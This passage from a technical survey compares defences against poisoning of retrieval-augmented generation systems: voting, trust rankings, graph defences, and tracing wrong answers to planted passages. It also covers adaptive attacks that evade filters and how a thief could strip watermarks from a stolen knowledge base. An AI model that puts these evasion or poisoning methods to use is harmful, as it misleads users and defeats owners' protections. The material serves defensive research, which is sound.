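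Other teams got weaker results with RobustRAG. Zhou and colleagues measured attack success on Natural Questions at 27% with one planted passage, 63% with three and 83% with five. RobustRAG also reduced accuracy without an attack from 71% to 61% on that dataset. Jiao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and five planted passages, and found that it lowered attack success from 40% to 30% on Natural Questions but raised it from 23% to 37% on MS-MARCO. RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover five planted passages, so the five-passage results do not contradict it.

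Estimates of the delay also differ. Xiang and colleagues report that answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 model calls per question and measured 11 to 12 times the delay, probably because they ran the calls one after another. Each call reads only one passage, so an owner who can run the calls in parallel should see a delay closer to the lower estimate.

### Facts that only one document contains

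If only one document contains a fact and an attacker plants another that contradicts it, a vote ends in a tie. Xiang and colleagues do not try to protect questions that rely on a single document. They argue that even a person could not answer reliably from the same passages, and that an attacker can fake a document's date or raise its ranking.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses web search rankings as a sign of trust. It checks a sample of the results for contradictions, and a malicious page ranked 25th is unlikely to be in that sample. Rankings are less useful as a sign of trust in a store that ranks passages by similarity to the question, because attackers write their passages to be similar to it. When Jiao and colleagues planted five passages per question, the attack still succeeded against this defence 30% to 48% of the time with Llama 2 13B.

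For a fact that appears in only one internal report, the owner must therefore rely mainly on controls outside the text. For example, the system could accept a drug's safe dose only from a document signed by the safety department, or show the user both conflicting values and their sources. These controls are slower than an automatic filter, but they do not require the true fact to appear several times.

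### Defences for graphs

Voting works best when one passage can answer the whole question. For questions that join several facts, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into single steps and protecting each one. Hop-wise Guard, a 2026 defence for graphs, also splits the question and checks each step. Protection weakens with each added step. If a defence could guarantee 36% of single-step answers and the steps were independent, it could guarantee only 13% of two-step answers.

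Many filters designed for text can detect little in a graph. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack on the summaries, links and scores that GraphRAG software builds to help its searches. Filters based on perplexity and paraphrasing missed more than 99% of the changes. The software writes the corrupted summaries itself, so they read normally, and a changed score contains no text to check.

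DMI-RAG, which Fei and colleagues presented as a poster, trains the language model to cope with a damaged graph. One program makes harmless changes to pieces of the graph, and another makes plausible but misleading ones. The language model learns to prefer answers based on clean facts to answers based on corrupted ones, and to recognise when a change has broken the graph's structure. As the model improves, the second program has to produce more convincing corruptions.

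The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA questions that each system answered with exactly the right words, before and after Fei and colleagues corrupted 30% of the graph's edges. All systems used Qwen 7B. ATM is an earlier method that also trains the model on misleading evidence.

| System | Clean graph | Corrupted graph | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0 |
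| RobustRAG | 41.7 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| ATM | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9 |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 |

With 10% of the edges corrupted, DMI-RAG's relative loss was 4.2%, compared with 12.3% for ATM. DMI-RAG took 38% longer to answer than an ordinary fine-tuned model. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 graphics processors, or about 620 to 830 processor-hours. The owner must also be able to retrain the model, which rules out many commercial models.

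Fei and colleagues also tested three attackers who knew how DMI-RAG worked. They report that the system detected these attackers' corruptions at least as well as random ones, but they don't report how many answers the attackers changed. The tests also involved widespread damage, whereas GRAGPoison uses a few false relations. A model that resists widespread damage might still give a wrong answer based on one well-supported false relation.

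### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some planted content will get through, so the owner also needs a way to find it. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system retrieves the top five passages for the user's question again.
2. A language model reads each passage and decides whether it pushes towards the reported answer. The instructions tell it to ignore whether that answer is true.
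3. The system removes the passages that do, and retrieves more to replace them.
4. It stops when it has five passages that do not support the reported answer.

Zhang and colleagues used RAGForensics to trace 50 wrong answers back to planted passages for each of three attacks on three collections. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. Searching for passages with unusual perplexity missed every planted passage in the Natural Questions collection.

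RAGForensics was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Some added a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the right answer, while others put the right answer inside the planted text. The method still missed no more than 4.7% of planted passages and wrongly flagged no more than 4.3% of clean ones. With five planted passages, an investigation takes at least ten model calls, but it runs only after a complaint, so ordinary users notice no delay.

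Some wrong answers come from the model rather than an attack. To check for this, the system removes the suspicious passages and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is at fault. They do not claim to trace attacks that cause random errors, because a random wrong answer gives too little evidence of which passage caused it.

The method depends on honest complaints. The model does not check whether the reported answer is true, so a malicious user could report a correct answer as wrong and have the system remove the passages that support it. The owner should set suspicious passages aside for review instead of deleting them. Provenance records also help, since the owner can use one confirmed fake to find everything else from the same source. They would also help a company that discovers a break-in late, which was Steinberg's concern.

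### How a thief could use the same filters

A thief who suspects that a stolen knowledge base contains false facts faces much the same problem as an owner whose knowledge base has been poisoned, and can run the same defensive software. Wang and colleagues tested four methods of cleaning AURA's graph, but none of the four sorts retrieved passages into groups, takes a vote or asks a language model what it already knows. Kwok and colleagues tried deletion, paraphrasing and web searches against SentinelRAG. The TrustRAG, RobustRAG and GuardRAG papers report tests against attacks, not against watermarks or adulterants, so the value of these defenses to a thief has to be estimated from how they work.

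TrustRAG's use of the model's own knowledge would probably help a thief most. But neither this nor checking facts against public sources would do much to clean the private part of a stolen graph, which is usually the valuable part.

Filters that look for groups of related texts threaten RAG-WM more than SentinelRAG. RAG-WM writes up to five texts for the same false relation, which resembles a poisoning attack. Attaching these texts to genuine documents may hide the pattern. Each SentinelRAG passage concerns a different invented thing, so a probe query should retrieve only one passage, leaving no group for a filter to find.

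Voting would not remove SentinelRAG's marks either, because no genuine passage offers a competing answer. With RobustRAG's settings, a keyword from the only passage that answers the question is always kept. RobustRAG would probably remove a word-level watermark such as WARD, however. It writes its final answer from a list of keywords, so little of the documents' original wording, which carries the watermark's surplus of green tokens, would reach the reply.

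DMI-RAG's training might help a thief use an adulterated graph without cleaning it. But Fei and colleagues corrupted at most 30% of the edges in their tests, while most of the triples in AURA's version of MetaQA were false. Dahal and Xiong's results suggest that warning the model about false facts may not help much, though they tested that instruction on fairly old models.

An owner who combines these methods has to run them in the right order. An authorised system should use AURA's key to remove the adulterants before taking a vote, because these false triples could otherwise outvote the true ones. Tracing tools can also mistake the owner's watermarks for an attack, so the owner needs to check any flagged passage against the secret list of marks before deleting it.
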